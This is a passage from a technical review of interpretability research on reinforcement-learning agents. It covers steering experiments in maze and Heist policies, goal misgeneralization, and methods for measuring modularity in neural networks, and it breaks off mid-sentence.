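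An easier test would use the existing network. The critic shares the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, and the reward it predicts depends partly on how far away the cheese is. If channel 55 encodes a belief about where the cheese is, moving its signal closer to the mouse should raise the critic's estimate, as moving real cheese closer presumably does. If the mouse changed course but the estimate stayed the same, the signal would look more like an instruction to the actor. For a fair comparison, the edit would have to be close to the natural strength of about 0.6, because the critic might react unpredictably to a value of 5.5.

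Another commenter under the original post proposed repeating the cheese-vector subtraction at every layer. Subtracting the cheese from the input image would trivially remove it, and the commenter expected the subtraction to keep working in later layers as long as the network was mainly decoding the image. The layer where it stopped working would be where the network had begun to plan. But the subtraction could also fail because the vector comes from a mouse at the starting square, and later layers may combine the cheese's location with the mouse's own position before any planning begins. Computing a fresh vector at each square would not help, because subtracting it would restore the no-cheese activations exactly, at any layer. A better version would take the vector from a different maze with the mouse and the cheese in the same two places, so that only the walls differed. If that vector worked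 in the middle layers and failed in later ones, the layer where it first failed would be where the network starts to combine the cheese's location with the route to it.

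## Inside a network that pursues several targets in order

The mouse in the maze had only cheese to look for, which is partly why it was hard to tell whether an edit had changed its goal or only its belief about where the cheese was. In a game with several kinds of target, an edit might make the agent pursue a different kind. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock and summarized in a forum post, looked for such edits in a network trained on Heist, another Procgen game.

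In Heist, the agent has to steal a gem from a maze. According to *EnvGen* (2024), the gem lies behind three layers of coloured locks, and the agent must open them in order. The order is always blue, green, red, and each lock needs a key of the same colour. Some levels have fewer locks, or none. Only the gem earns a reward, so the keys are only a means of reaching it.

The Cape Town team used the design with five convolutional layers from *Understanding RL Vision*. It has no memory, so the agent has to tell from the picture which keys it still needs. Cobbe and colleagues found that small networks often struggle with the variety of Procgen levels. This network learned Heist only when it trained on an unlimited supply of levels instead of the usual few hundred. After about 800 million steps, it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. The ordinary PPO agents in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements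 in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) scored 29.6 out of 100 on the same game, though probably with much less training.

### Blue first, even without locks

To see what the agent pursues when it can choose freely, the team built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put the gem in one arm and a key in each of the other three. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but about 93% of the time it collected the blue key first. Like the agents that gathered useless keys in the keys-and-chests levels, it pursued something that had only been a means to the reward.

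Training gave the network little reason not to go for the blue key first. Each key came with a lock, so this was never a mistake. Detours also reduced its return very little, because with a discount of 0.999 per step, 20 extra steps lower the value of the gem by only 2%. Brown and Young, by comparison, penalized their agents 0.1 per step on the way to a target with a reward of 1, so ten wasted steps cancelled out that reward.

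This agent's goal is not obvious. The agent could be described as having four goals that it pursues in turn, or as having only the gem as its goal. In the second description, fetching the blue key first is part of its skill at getting the gem, which it misapplies when there are no locks. Choosing the next object is then part of the agent's capability. So even if one part of the network chose the next object and another found the way there, both parts would belong to the capability.

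### Shared channels

The team's first experiment inside the network used a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and a single object at the end of an arm. The agent walked through the maze once. At each step, the team made four versions of the picture, identical except that the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem, so any difference between the four sets of activations had to come from the object.

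Mini and colleagues had found channels that seemed dedicated to cheese, but in the later layers of the Heist network, the Cape Town team found channels that were active for all four objects at different levels. When they plotted a channel's average activation over the walk for each object, the four curves rose and fell together at different heights. The average correlation between the curves was 0.956 in the second-to-last convolutional layer and 0.931 in the last.

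The high correlations are not very surprising, because the four pictures are identical apart from one small object, so whatever changes as the agent walks changes in all of them. The gaps between the curves are more informative, but they don't show that a channel's level marks the current target. A channel may respond more strongly to the blue key than to the yellow gem because of its colour. With only one object in the maze, the experiment can't separate a response to seeing the blue key from a response to the blue key being the next target.

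The team suggests that networks with several targets may represent targets differently from networks with one. However, the two networks also differ in size. The layer that Mini and colleagues studied has 128 channels, while the last convolutional layer of the Heist network has 32. A network with few channels may have to use each one for several purposes.

To check this, the team trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. The autoencoders might have separated any signals for different objects that the network had packed into the same channels, but a single feature, like a single channel, could still draw the agent to several of the objects, depending on the value the team gave it at the object's location. Most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so these results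 show what the later weights can respond to, not how the network ordinarily picks a target.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation determines the target, raising or lowering it everywhere should change what the agent pursues. The team tested this in the cross-shaped maze with a very simple activation edit. They added the same number b to every activation in a layer:

A′ = A + b.

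The cheese vector, by comparison, has a separate number for each activation.

| Layer edited | Constant added | Object | How often the agent went for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Last convolutional (conv4a) | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Last convolutional (conv4a) | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Second convolutional (conv2a) | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| Second convolutional (conv2a) | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |

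The agent more often collected nothing when the constants were extreme, but it usually still reached some object. The team had tried many other edits, including vectors like those of Mini and colleagues, and found them far less effective.

This is closer to an interventional split than anything in the maze network, because the edit changes which object the agent collects without containing any information about where the objects are. But a maze with four arms needs little navigation beyond choosing an arm, so the test doesn't show that the edited agent can still navigate a complicated maze. The objects may also have stayed in the same arms throughout. The post describes varying each object's position within its arm, and mentions swapping objects between arms only for a later experiment. If the green key was always in the same arm, an edit that made the agent favour that direction would have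 produced the same 94%.

The team thinks this happens because the edit imitates a later stage of the game. Over an episode, average activations in many channels start strongly negative and jump each time the agent collects something. Adding a positive constant would therefore make the activations look as they do once the blue key is gone, when the green key comes next. If so, the edit changes the network's estimate of how far the agent has got but leaves its order of preference alone. That would make it a change of belief, as moving the cheese signal probably was.

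But this explanation covers only some of the results. Subtracting a constant should push the activations back towards the start of the game, when the blue key is the target, but it sends the agent to the red key. The team is unsure why and suggests some kind of wraparound may be responsible. They also acknowledge that it is hard to predict which constant will produce which target, so finding the constant for a particular target takes trial and error.

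Editing the first convolutional layer steered the agent to the gem 50% of the time, far more often than editing any later layer did. The team thinks this edit bypasses the learned order because it acts before the network has combined its information about the objects. The edit might also work by distorting the visual information passed to later layers. The first layer responds directly to the colours in the picture, so adding a constant there could make a key hard to recognize and leave the gem as the most conspicuous object.

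### Blanking out part of the maze

After seeing the upward jumps, the team checked where the negative values were in each channel. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, strongly negative values lay along the corridors that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around it rose to nearly zero. Over one episode, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. The team calls this spatial gating, meaning that negative values mark the regions that still matter and disappear as the agent finishes with each one.

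To test whether the agent depends on these marks, the team set the activations in chosen regions to zero without changing the maze. When they did this for three arms of the cross, the agent ignored the blue key and went to the green key in the fourth. In their tests, zeroing the activations redirected the agent to the remaining region every time. It also worked when they shuffled the objects between arms, so the effect depended on the location and not on a particular object. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to redirect the agent.

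This is better causal evidence than the added constants, because zero is within the normal range of activations and close to what the network produces after the agent collects an object. The team describes the effect as repulsion, but it may be simpler. Blanking a region probably hides whatever is in it, as subtracting the cheese vector hid the cheese. An agent that detects nothing in three arms and a key in the fourth will go to the fourth even if nothing repels it from the others. One could test this by blanking a stretch of corridor between the agent and the only object in the maze. If blanking only hides things, the agent should walk straight through.

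The marks also depend on which objects remain and follow the corridors, so a single channel reflects both the targets and the layout of the maze. This makes it harder to argue that the convolutional layers only select a target and that the route is computed later.

### Does the target come before the direction?

The team nevertheless concludes that the network works in two stages, first identifying the target and then planning how to reach it. Their evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. For each layer, the team trained one probe to predict the current target and another to predict the direction to move.

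| Layer | Target correct | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional (conv1a) | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Second convolutional (conv2a) | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Second-to-last convolutional (conv3a) | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Last convolutional (conv4a) | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected (fc1) | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected (fc2) | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Last fully connected (fc3) | 20.4% | 21.1% |

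In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input and the grid layout is gone. The table omits one of the five convolutional layers, probably the third, which had the clearest object detectors in *Understanding RL Vision*.

Target accuracy peaks early and direction accuracy peaks late, as expected if the network works in two stages. But direction accuracy has already made about nine tenths of its rise by conv3a, where it is 63.6% and target accuracy is highest. It falls to 51.7% in the next layer, which would be odd if the network were steadily turning targets into directions, and then recovers to its peak of 67.3% in fc2. Target accuracy is still 76.8% in that layer. The post contrasts the small rise in direction accuracy after conv3a with a fall in target accuracy from 99.3% to 20.4%, but the 20.4% comes from fc3, where direction accuracy has also collapsed.

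That collapse is suspicious. According to the team, both kinds of information are lost in fc3 because the network compresses them into action probabilities and a value estimate. But the action probabilities determine which way the agent moves, so a probe that reads them should be able to predict the direction. The first row has a similar problem. The team found individual channels in conv1a that detect blue keys, red keys or the gem with over 90% accuracy, and a probe on the whole layer could have used those channels. The two tasks may differ slightly, but the chance-level scores at both ends of the table may reflect how the probes were trained more than what the layers contain.

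Even the 99.3% result may not mean that the network has selected a target. In an ordinary level, the current target is the first of blue, green, red and gem that is still in the maze, so a probe that can tell which keys are left can name the target whether or not the network has singled it out. Adding a constant in conv2a that sends the agent to the red key while the blue key is still there could test this. A probe on a later layer should then output "red" if that layer represents the chosen target, and "blue" if it represents only which keys remain.

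The direction scores need a similar check, because a probe could often guess the right move from the object's position without using the walls. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* avoided this problem with its single-wall comparison. That comparison showed that the route had already affected the signal before the maze network's fully connected layers. The Heist probe results fit a gradual shift in emphasis from objects to moves better than a boundary between target selection and navigation.

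### One network in one game

Most of these results come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The team confirmed that spatial gating appears at other checkpoints, but the roles of particular channels change between them. They tested only one game and one compressed design, and they say the most important next step is to replicate the results in others. No replication seems to have appeared so far.

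Another network with the same training might also behave differently. *MultiSTEVE-1s* compared agents that follow instructions in Minecraft and found that agents whose training differed by a single flipped bit acted nearly as differently as agents with different starting weights and data. The agents were about equally capable on familiar tasks, but in one unfamiliar setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. The cross-shaped maze is also an unfamiliar setting, so the 93% preference for blue could vary a lot between Heist networks with the same reward in training.

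The nearest comparable experiment gave a different result. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied an agent that plays the survival game Craftax. The agent's network is a transformer that receives past observations as well as the current one. Probes for the agent's current goal did no better than a baseline, and steering with the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. However, transplanting a small number of weights did change what it pursued.

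## How modularity is measured in trained neural networks

Activation edits leave the weights alone, so they can't show whether separate weights carry the goal and the capability. To test for a structural split, researchers need to divide the weights into parts and check that the parts do different jobs. One family of measures is based only on how strongly the network's units connect to one another, and the other on what the network can still do when some of its weights are missing. The two can disagree, because strongly connected units need not do the same job. Most of these measures were developed on image classifiers, arithmetic networks and language models, though a few researchers have since applied them to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

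### Treating the network as a graph

Researchers can measure modularity from the weights by treating the network as a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each unit is a point (or each channel, in a convolutional network), and each connection is an edge whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. A modular graph divides into groups with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them.

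Newman's modularity, Q, compares the edges inside groups with what chance would produce:

Q = (1/2m) Σ ( A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m ) δ(c_i, c_j).

The sum runs over all pairs of units i and j. A_ij is the strength of the edge between them, k_i is the total strength of the edges at unit i, and m is the total strength of all edges. The fraction k_i k_j / 2m is the expected strength of the edge between i and j if edges joined units at random. δ is 1 if the two units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise.

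Suppose six units form two triangles, and one edge joins a corner of one triangle to a corner of the other. There are 7 edges, all of strength 1. If each triangle is a group, 6 of the 7 edges lie inside groups. Each triangle has half of the edge ends, so joining the ends at random would put a quarter of the edges inside each triangle, or half in total. Q is therefore 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Putting all six units in one group gives a Q of 0.

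The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much strength crosses the boundaries:

n-cut = Σ W(X) / vol(X),

where the sum is over the groups X, W(X) is the strength of the edges that leave the group, and vol(X) is the sum of k_i over its units. Each triangle has 7 edge ends, one of which leads out, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. A lower n-cut means a more modular graph.

Without the division by volume, the minimum cut often just splits off a few tiny groups, as *GANC* (2011) explains. Suppose a seventh unit is connected to one of the triangles only by an edge of strength 0.5. The minimum cut would split off this unit, because 0.5 is less than the total strength of 1 between the triangles. But that split has an n-cut of about 1.03, while separating the triangles gives 0.27.

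The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the divided value is the probability that this edge leads out of the group. For the original two triangles, it is 14%.

### Finding the groups

No known fast method always finds the best division, so researchers use approximations. Spectral clustering gives each unit a set of coordinates and groups units whose coordinates are similar. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths and D the matrix with the totals k_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm computes the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A). Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per unit, that the matrix only rescales. The eigenvectors with the smallest scaling factors vary little between strongly connected units.

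For the two triangles, the first eigenvector has the same value at every unit, so it can't separate them. The second has values of about 1, 1 and 0.59 in one triangle and −0.59, −1 and −1 in the other, where ±0.59 are the values at the two joined corners. Grouping units with similar values recovers the triangles. The user has to choose the number of groups in advance.

The Louvain algorithm searches for the grouping of units that maximizes Q, without needing the number of groups in advance. Every unit starts as its own group. The algorithm moves units one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single unit and repeats the process.

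Q is poorly suited to layered networks because its baseline allows an edge between any two units, but these networks usually connect only neighbouring layers. For example, if a network has four equally sized layers and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer with the same weight, splitting it between the second and third layers gives a Q of about 0.17, even though the units within each layer are interchangeable.

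Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that Louvain groups often span too few layers, partly because each input connects to so many units. Their version of the algorithm leaves the inputs out at first, then merges neighbouring groups for as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first score is isolation, the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside it. The second measures how well these groups match another set, which the algorithm finds from correlations between the units' activations and which therefore gives some evidence about function.

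### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

Uneven weights can make a graph look modular by chance, since a few large weights may happen to tie some units together. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. It divided every network into 12 groups by spectral clustering and computed the n-cut.

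Some of the networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and some with pruning, which here deleted 90% of the weights. The table gives the n-cut for a selection of the networks and, in brackets, the share of connection strength that leaves an average group. The last column counts the networks that were significantly more modular than their shuffled versions. In every row but the last, this means that the network was more modular than all 50 of its shuffled versions.

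| Network and training | Trained | Shuffled | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 (84%) | 10.17 (85%) | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 (70%) | 9.25 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, dropout and pruning | 10.27 (86%) | 10.07 (84%) | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, small photographs | 8.19 (68%) | 3.82 (32%) | 0 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 6.34 (53%) | 7.98 (66%) | 5 of 5 |
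| VGG-16, the ImageNet photographs | 7.80 (65%) | 8.21 (68%) | 1 of 1 |

Trained networks are often more modular than chance, but this is less consistent for convolutional networks, the kind that play CoinRun and the maze game. The differences are also modest. Even in the most modular network in the table, more than half of an average group's connection strength goes to other groups, compared with 14% for the two triangles.

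A split into goal and capability would presumably have two parts, but the effect disappeared when Filan and colleagues divided each network into two groups instead of 12. None of the 40 pruned, fully connected networks they tested this way was significantly more modular than its shuffles. This is weak evidence against a two-way split in a policy, because these networks classified images. The n-cut also favours groups of similar total strength, so it could miss a split in which the goal uses far fewer weights than the capability.

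Filan's team also tested the idea that modularity arises when a network can work on parts of a task independently. They trained networks on pairs of digits side by side. In one version, the answer was the last digit of the sum, so the network could process each half separately before combining them. In the other, both halves showed the same digit, which was the answer. The networks trained on sums were more modular relative to their shuffles, as expected. But networks trained on two unrelated kinds of image, digits and sets of lines to count, had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either kind alone. If each kind had its own region of the network, the n-cut should have been lower than both.

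In another experiment, networks learned random labels for 3,000 images of random pixels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels and were significantly more modular than their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffles. Ordinary digit networks with the same pruning scored 8.88, compared with 9.18. The effect disappeared when there were too many random images to memorize. Modularity therefore seems to come from learning, but it can appear even when the task has no meaningful parts.

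### Damaging the groups

In a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such groups have specific functions. They found groups by spectral clustering, using either the weights or correlations between activations, and split any group that spanned several layers into one piece per layer. They then disabled each piece by setting the weights into and out of its units to zero, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling each of 19 random sets of units of the same size in the same layer.

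If p_i is the rank of piece i among the random sets, as a fraction, with low values for the most damaging pieces, the results for a network combine into

F = −(1/n) Σ log p_i,

where n is the number of pieces. This is about 0.98 if the pieces are no different from random sets, and higher if unusually many are near the top. For VGG-16, using groups from the weights of the whole network, F was 2.54.

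F can be high because a few pieces are very important, even if the others matter less than random sets. Hod and colleagues also compared the average damage, which was clearly greater than for random sets in only 5 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method. Four of those five used VGG-16.

They also checked whether pieces specialized by class. If a piece served mainly to recognize aeroplanes, disabling it should hurt accuracy on aeroplanes much more than on other classes. In all 20 combinations, disabling a piece spread the damage more evenly across classes, on average, than disabling a random set of units. The pieces looked more specialized in another test, in which the researchers generated an image to excite all the units in a piece at once. In 14 of the 20 combinations, these images excited the pieces clearly more than images generated the same way for random sets excited those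 sets. The units in a piece thus often respond to related features, even though they don't serve a particular class.

A group found from the weights is therefore only a candidate for a functional part, and grouping could also miss functional parts that exist. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that units can act as mere "wires", with the weights doing the actual computation. If two computations pass through the same units using different weights, any method that assigns whole units to groups would fail to separate them.

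### Learning which weights a task needs

Csordás and colleagues instead search for the weights that a chosen subtask needs. They freeze a trained network and give each weight a number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at 1/(1 + e^(−l)). The probabilities start at 0.9. A second round of training adjusts only these numbers, rewarding good performance on the subtask and penalizing weights that are likely to stay. At the end, weights with a probability above one half stay and the rest become zero. This selection is called a mask. Inverting the mask removes only the weights it had kept, which shows what the network can do without them.

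In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. With the addition mask applied, a feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the wrong mask tended to produce invalid answers, so the two operations seem more entangled in that network.

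In another experiment, networks learned two separate additions, each with its own inputs and outputs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the mask for the first sum and with that mask's inverse. All sums were modulo 100, so random guessing would be correct 1% of the time.

| Network | Weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
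| Feedforward | All the others | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent | Those for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent | All the others | 2% | 100% |

The networks learned to add each pair of numbers with largely separate weights, instead of learning addition once and using it for both pairs. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because ordinary weights must route information to a shared part and transform it at the same time. They conclude that separation depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on what the network does with it.

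A network trained to reach either cheese or a gem might contain two complete navigators, one for each target. Masking would reveal two separate sets of weights, but each set would combine a goal with the skill to reach it. To split into a goal and a capability, the network would also have to use the same navigator for both targets.

### Tests of structural compositionality

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used masks to look for different subroutines inside a single task. In one task, a network is given four pictures, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network has to pick the fourth. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn what the combination looks like without separating the two.

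The researchers trained networks to nearly perfect accuracy, then learned a mask for one subroutine, such as "inside". They ran the masked network on two sets of puzzles, one where the odd picture broke only the "inside" rule and one where it broke only the "touching" rule. If the network has separate subroutines, the masked version should do better on the first set, and the version with the mask inverted should do better on the second. If the network learned only the combination, each version should do equally well on both sets.

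Image and language networks generally showed the pattern expected of separate subroutines, though the strength varied. In a task that combined whether shapes touched with how many there were, the weights for touching formed a small separate part of the network, while those for number seemed to be spread more widely. A pretrained language network separated its subroutines more consistently than one trained from scratch, but pretraining did not have this effect in image networks.

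Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly initialized networks, because a search over millions of weights might assemble a working subroutine that the original network never used. Three of their results were not significantly different from this control. The inverted-mask test is a further safeguard, because removing a subroutine the network never used should do little harm. The method's main limitation is that the researcher has to name the subroutines in advance. Someone looking for a goal would need examples that require the goal but not the capability, which are harder to construct than pictures that test for touching.

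### Decomposing the weights

Newer methods try to find the parts without naming their jobs first. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where U_c and V_c are lists of numbers. Each piece responds to one pattern of incoming activations, V_c, and adds one pattern to the output, U_c. Unlike a mask, this can divide a single weight between several pieces.

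Many such sums add up to the same matrix, so the method looks for one in which each input needs as few pieces as possible and each piece is as simple as possible. A second network learns to predict how necessary each piece is for a given input. Removing the unnecessary pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. Only removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because if two pieces cancelled each other out, removing both would change nothing, even though removing either one would. The method should therefore count both as necessary. During training, it also searches for the combinations that change the output most, so that the output has to stay the same even for those.

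The decomposition ended with about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position in a text. Using only the necessary pieces raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The pieces withstood 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations fairly well, but at 160 steps the output barely resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable. Many of the pieces have recognizable roles, and those in the attention layers typically span several attention heads.

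*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version that needs less compute because it recovers only the parts that process a chosen subset of the data. In a maze network, that subset could be the mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The first method of this kind, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with a small error. Results for a language model or a maze policy can't be checked this way, because nobody knows their true mechanisms.

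These methods depend on the network not needing all its parts for every input, so a constant goal could be hard to isolate. If a CoinRun agent has weights that make it go right, it may need them for every input, along with some of the weights it uses to move at all. The methods might still separate the two sets of weights by requiring each piece to be simple. A pull towards cheese should be easier to find, because a mouse doesn't need it in a maze without cheese.

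### What would count as a structural split

To show a structural split, researchers would have to find two largely separate sets of weights, one for the goal and one for the capability, and damage each in turn. Damaging the goal weights should leave the agent moving skilfully but no longer heading for its target, while damaging the capability weights should leave it still heading for its target but getting stuck or dying on the way. The edits that made a CoinRun agent blind to saws come close to the second result for one skill.

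An agent that loses either skill or direction reaches its target less often, so researchers need to score the two separately. For the mouse, they could score direction from its failed attempts, as in the proposed test with unfamiliar obstacles, and skill from how rarely it walks into walls or retraces its steps.

A test for separate goal weights must distinguish them from weights that detect the target. Deleting a mouse's cheese detector would stop it from seeking cheese and leave its navigation intact, but this would separate perception from navigation, not a goal from a capability. After researchers delete the goal weights, the network should still represent where the cheese is, which they could check in the channels that track it. The capability weights should also work for more than one target, to rule out a separate navigator for each.

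The same damage to random weights in the same layers should not produce the same pattern, and the result should hold in several networks trained separately. Some overlap is compatible with a split, since even addition and multiplication shared weights near the inputs and outputs. But if removing the goal weights spared the agent's skill, while any damage to its skill also stopped it from pursuing its goal, the separation would be one-way. The goal could be removed, but the capability would still depend on weights that also carry the goal.

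## What modularity measurements find in reinforcement-learning policies

Nobody seems to have measured modularity in the CoinRun or maze networks. Soligo and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of trained policies, but their networks were far smaller, and they altered the training to make modules appear. Each module they found handles movement along a different axis of the grid, rather than a goal or a capability.

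### A price on long connections

Soligo and colleagues used three grid games. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal in a 4 by 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The second is a 3 by 3 by 2 version of the first. In the third, the agent has to go to one of two keys in a 4 by 4 grid, and reaching the wrong key ends the episode. The network receives each object's coordinates relative to the agent, not a picture, and in the key game it also receives the identity of the target key. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, using a separate actor and critic with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

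To encourage modules, they gave every unit a position in a plane and penalized the actor for long connections. The penalty is

L = λ Σ log( (d_ij − 0.95)·|w_ij| + 1 ),

where the sum is over all connections, d_ij is the length of a connection, w_ij is its weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neighbouring layers are 1 apart, so lengths range from 1, for a connection straight ahead, to about 1.41. Subtracting 0.95 leaves 0.05 and 0.46, which makes a small weight about nine times as expensive on the longest connection as on the shortest.

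During training, the algorithm also swapped the positions of strongly connected units whenever this lowered the penalty. The inputs and outputs could move too, so the researchers did not decide in advance which would end up side by side. Later they deleted the weakest weights and trained the network further without the penalty.

As the penalty λ rose, groups appeared first in the later layers, while the first layer still sent the same inputs to several groups. With a strong penalty, the groups in the obstacle games became completely independent. Averaged over the three games, isolation (the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside it) rose from 0.775 at the weakest reported penalty to 0.949 at the strongest. Isolation was lower in the key game, where it rose from 0.656 to 0.820.

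The loss in performance depended on the game. At the point where modules emerged, the average return was 11.4% lower in the flat obstacle game and 12.5% lower in the three-dimensional one, but only 0.8% lower in the key game. Training took 17% longer. The resulting networks had at most about a tenth of the usual number of parameters.

### One module for each direction

To find out what the modules did, the researchers set every parameter in a module to −50, which was meant to disable it, and ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. The table gives the results for two of their networks.

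| Game | Module disabled | Moves along that axis | Episodes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, three dimensions | Forward/backward | 36% → 6% | 77% → 40% |
| Obstacles, three dimensions | Left/right | 43% → 6% | 77% → 45% |
| Obstacles, three dimensions | Up/down | 21% → 6% | 77% → 53% |
| Keys | Up/down | 51% → 2% | 94% → 35% |
| Keys | Left/right | 49% → 3% | 94% → 39% |

Each module controls one axis. The separation was less complete in a key-game network trained with a weaker penalty, where disabling the left/right module only reduced left/right moves from 50% to 28%. The number of modules also matches the number of axes. Soligo and colleagues trained another agent on Pong, where the paddle moves along one line, and found one module.

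This fits the conclusion Csordás and colleagues drew from their arithmetic networks, that separation depends mostly on where information enters and leaves. The horizontal coordinates matter for moving left and right, the vertical ones for moving up and down, and the two computations depend little on each other. The channels for "up" and "right" in the last convolutional layer of the maze network suggest a similar division, although nobody has checked whether separate weights produce them.

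None of the modules separates goal from capability. The nearest thing to a goal in these networks is the identity of the target key, and both modules in the key game used it however strong the penalty was. Each module controls movement along one axis and has its own copy of the goal, so disabling one removes both the agent's tendency to head for the key along that axis and its ability to move along it.

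Soligo and colleagues argue that the remaining modules still make good decisions, because the share of moves that ended in failure did not increase in the obstacle games. But in the three-dimensional game, the share of episodes that failed rose from 23% to between 47% and 60%. The damaged agent made many more moves per episode, and an agent that paced back and forth in a safe spot would also have a low failure rate per move.

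They also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. In the key game, doing this to the up/down module made nearly 99% of the agent's moves vertical and cut its success rate to 14%. The agent may have been avoiding the key along that axis, which would be a limited interventional split between goal and capability. It could equally be that the altered module kept pushing the agent into a wall. The published counts of moves and outcomes are consistent with both explanations.

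The penalty also had a side effect that is more relevant to the split between goal and capability. As λ increased in the obstacle games, the networks relied more on the goal's coordinates and less on the obstacles', until they used only the goal's. The agents seem to have kept their target but lost the ability to dodge obstacles. This pattern is the reverse of goal misgeneralization, and the behavioural tests in CoinRun and the maze never clearly produced it. However, it resulted from a penalty during training rather than a new environment.

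The method may also be badly suited to finding a goal module. A goal and a capability would normally work in series, with one part choosing a destination and the other finding the way there. Parts that work in series have to be connected, so measures based on weak connections between groups tend to favour parts that work side by side. The algorithm that Soligo and colleagues used adds to this bias by merging neighbouring groups when that increases isolation. In the key game, each module might first pick out the target key's coordinate and then use it to choose a move, and disabling the whole module would not reveal these two steps.

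### Networks that evolve their own connections

Modularity can also rise without a penalty on long connections. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) is an evolutionary method that changes a network's connections as well as its weights. In 2022, researchers ran it on three reinforcement-learning tasks, both with and without an extra reward for modularity, and found that structural modularity increased considerably over the generations.

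This may reflect a bias in NEAT towards modular networks rather than an advantage of modular policies. The researchers suspect such a bias because modularity sometimes kept rising after performance had levelled off. They also searched for the best network at each of many combinations of features, and found that the relation between modularity and performance depended on the other features and on the task. They concluded that rewarding modularity directly is unlikely to help. They measured only the structure of the networks, so their results don't show what any group of units did.

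### Why a single goal gives little reason to separate it

Simulated evolution usually produces networks that don't divide into separate parts. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) attributes this to non-modular solutions being far more numerous and usually scoring slightly better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because so many possible changes connect the modules that one of them nearly always improves the score.

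Their model shows why with very little mathematics. A system has two inputs, v₁ and v₂, and its first output is

u₁ = a·v₁ + b·v₂.

A system scores well if its outputs are right, minus a small penalty proportional to the sum of its squared weights. Suppose the correct outputs for the inputs (1, 1) are (1, 1), and let a and b be the first output's weights on the first and second inputs. Any a and b that add up to 1 give the right first output. The modular choice, a = 1 and b = 0, uses only the matching input, and its squared weights sum to 1. The squared weights of the mixed choice, a = b = ½, sum to ¼ + ¼ = ½, which halves the penalty, so the system evolves toward the mixed choice. The second output works the same way.

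Suppose the goal now alternates with a second one, turning (1, −1) into (1, −1). This requires a − b = 1, and the only weights that satisfy both goals are a = 1 and b = 0. Alternating between the goals therefore favours the modular design, though neither goal does so alone.

The same sums give a rough model of the maze network. Let v₁ be the direction of the cheese and v₂ the direction of the top-right corner. When the two always agree, a network does well by relying on either cue, and a preference for small weights spreads its reliance over both. Moving the cheese during training makes the cues disagree, but this only teaches the network which target to pursue. It doesn't favor storing that target separately from the skill of reaching it, because the same maze image still always has the same correct move.

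For that, the goal has to change while the skills it needs stay the same. Kashtan and Alon proposed this idea, called modularly varying goals, in 2005. In one of their experiments they evolved logic circuits to compute

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z),

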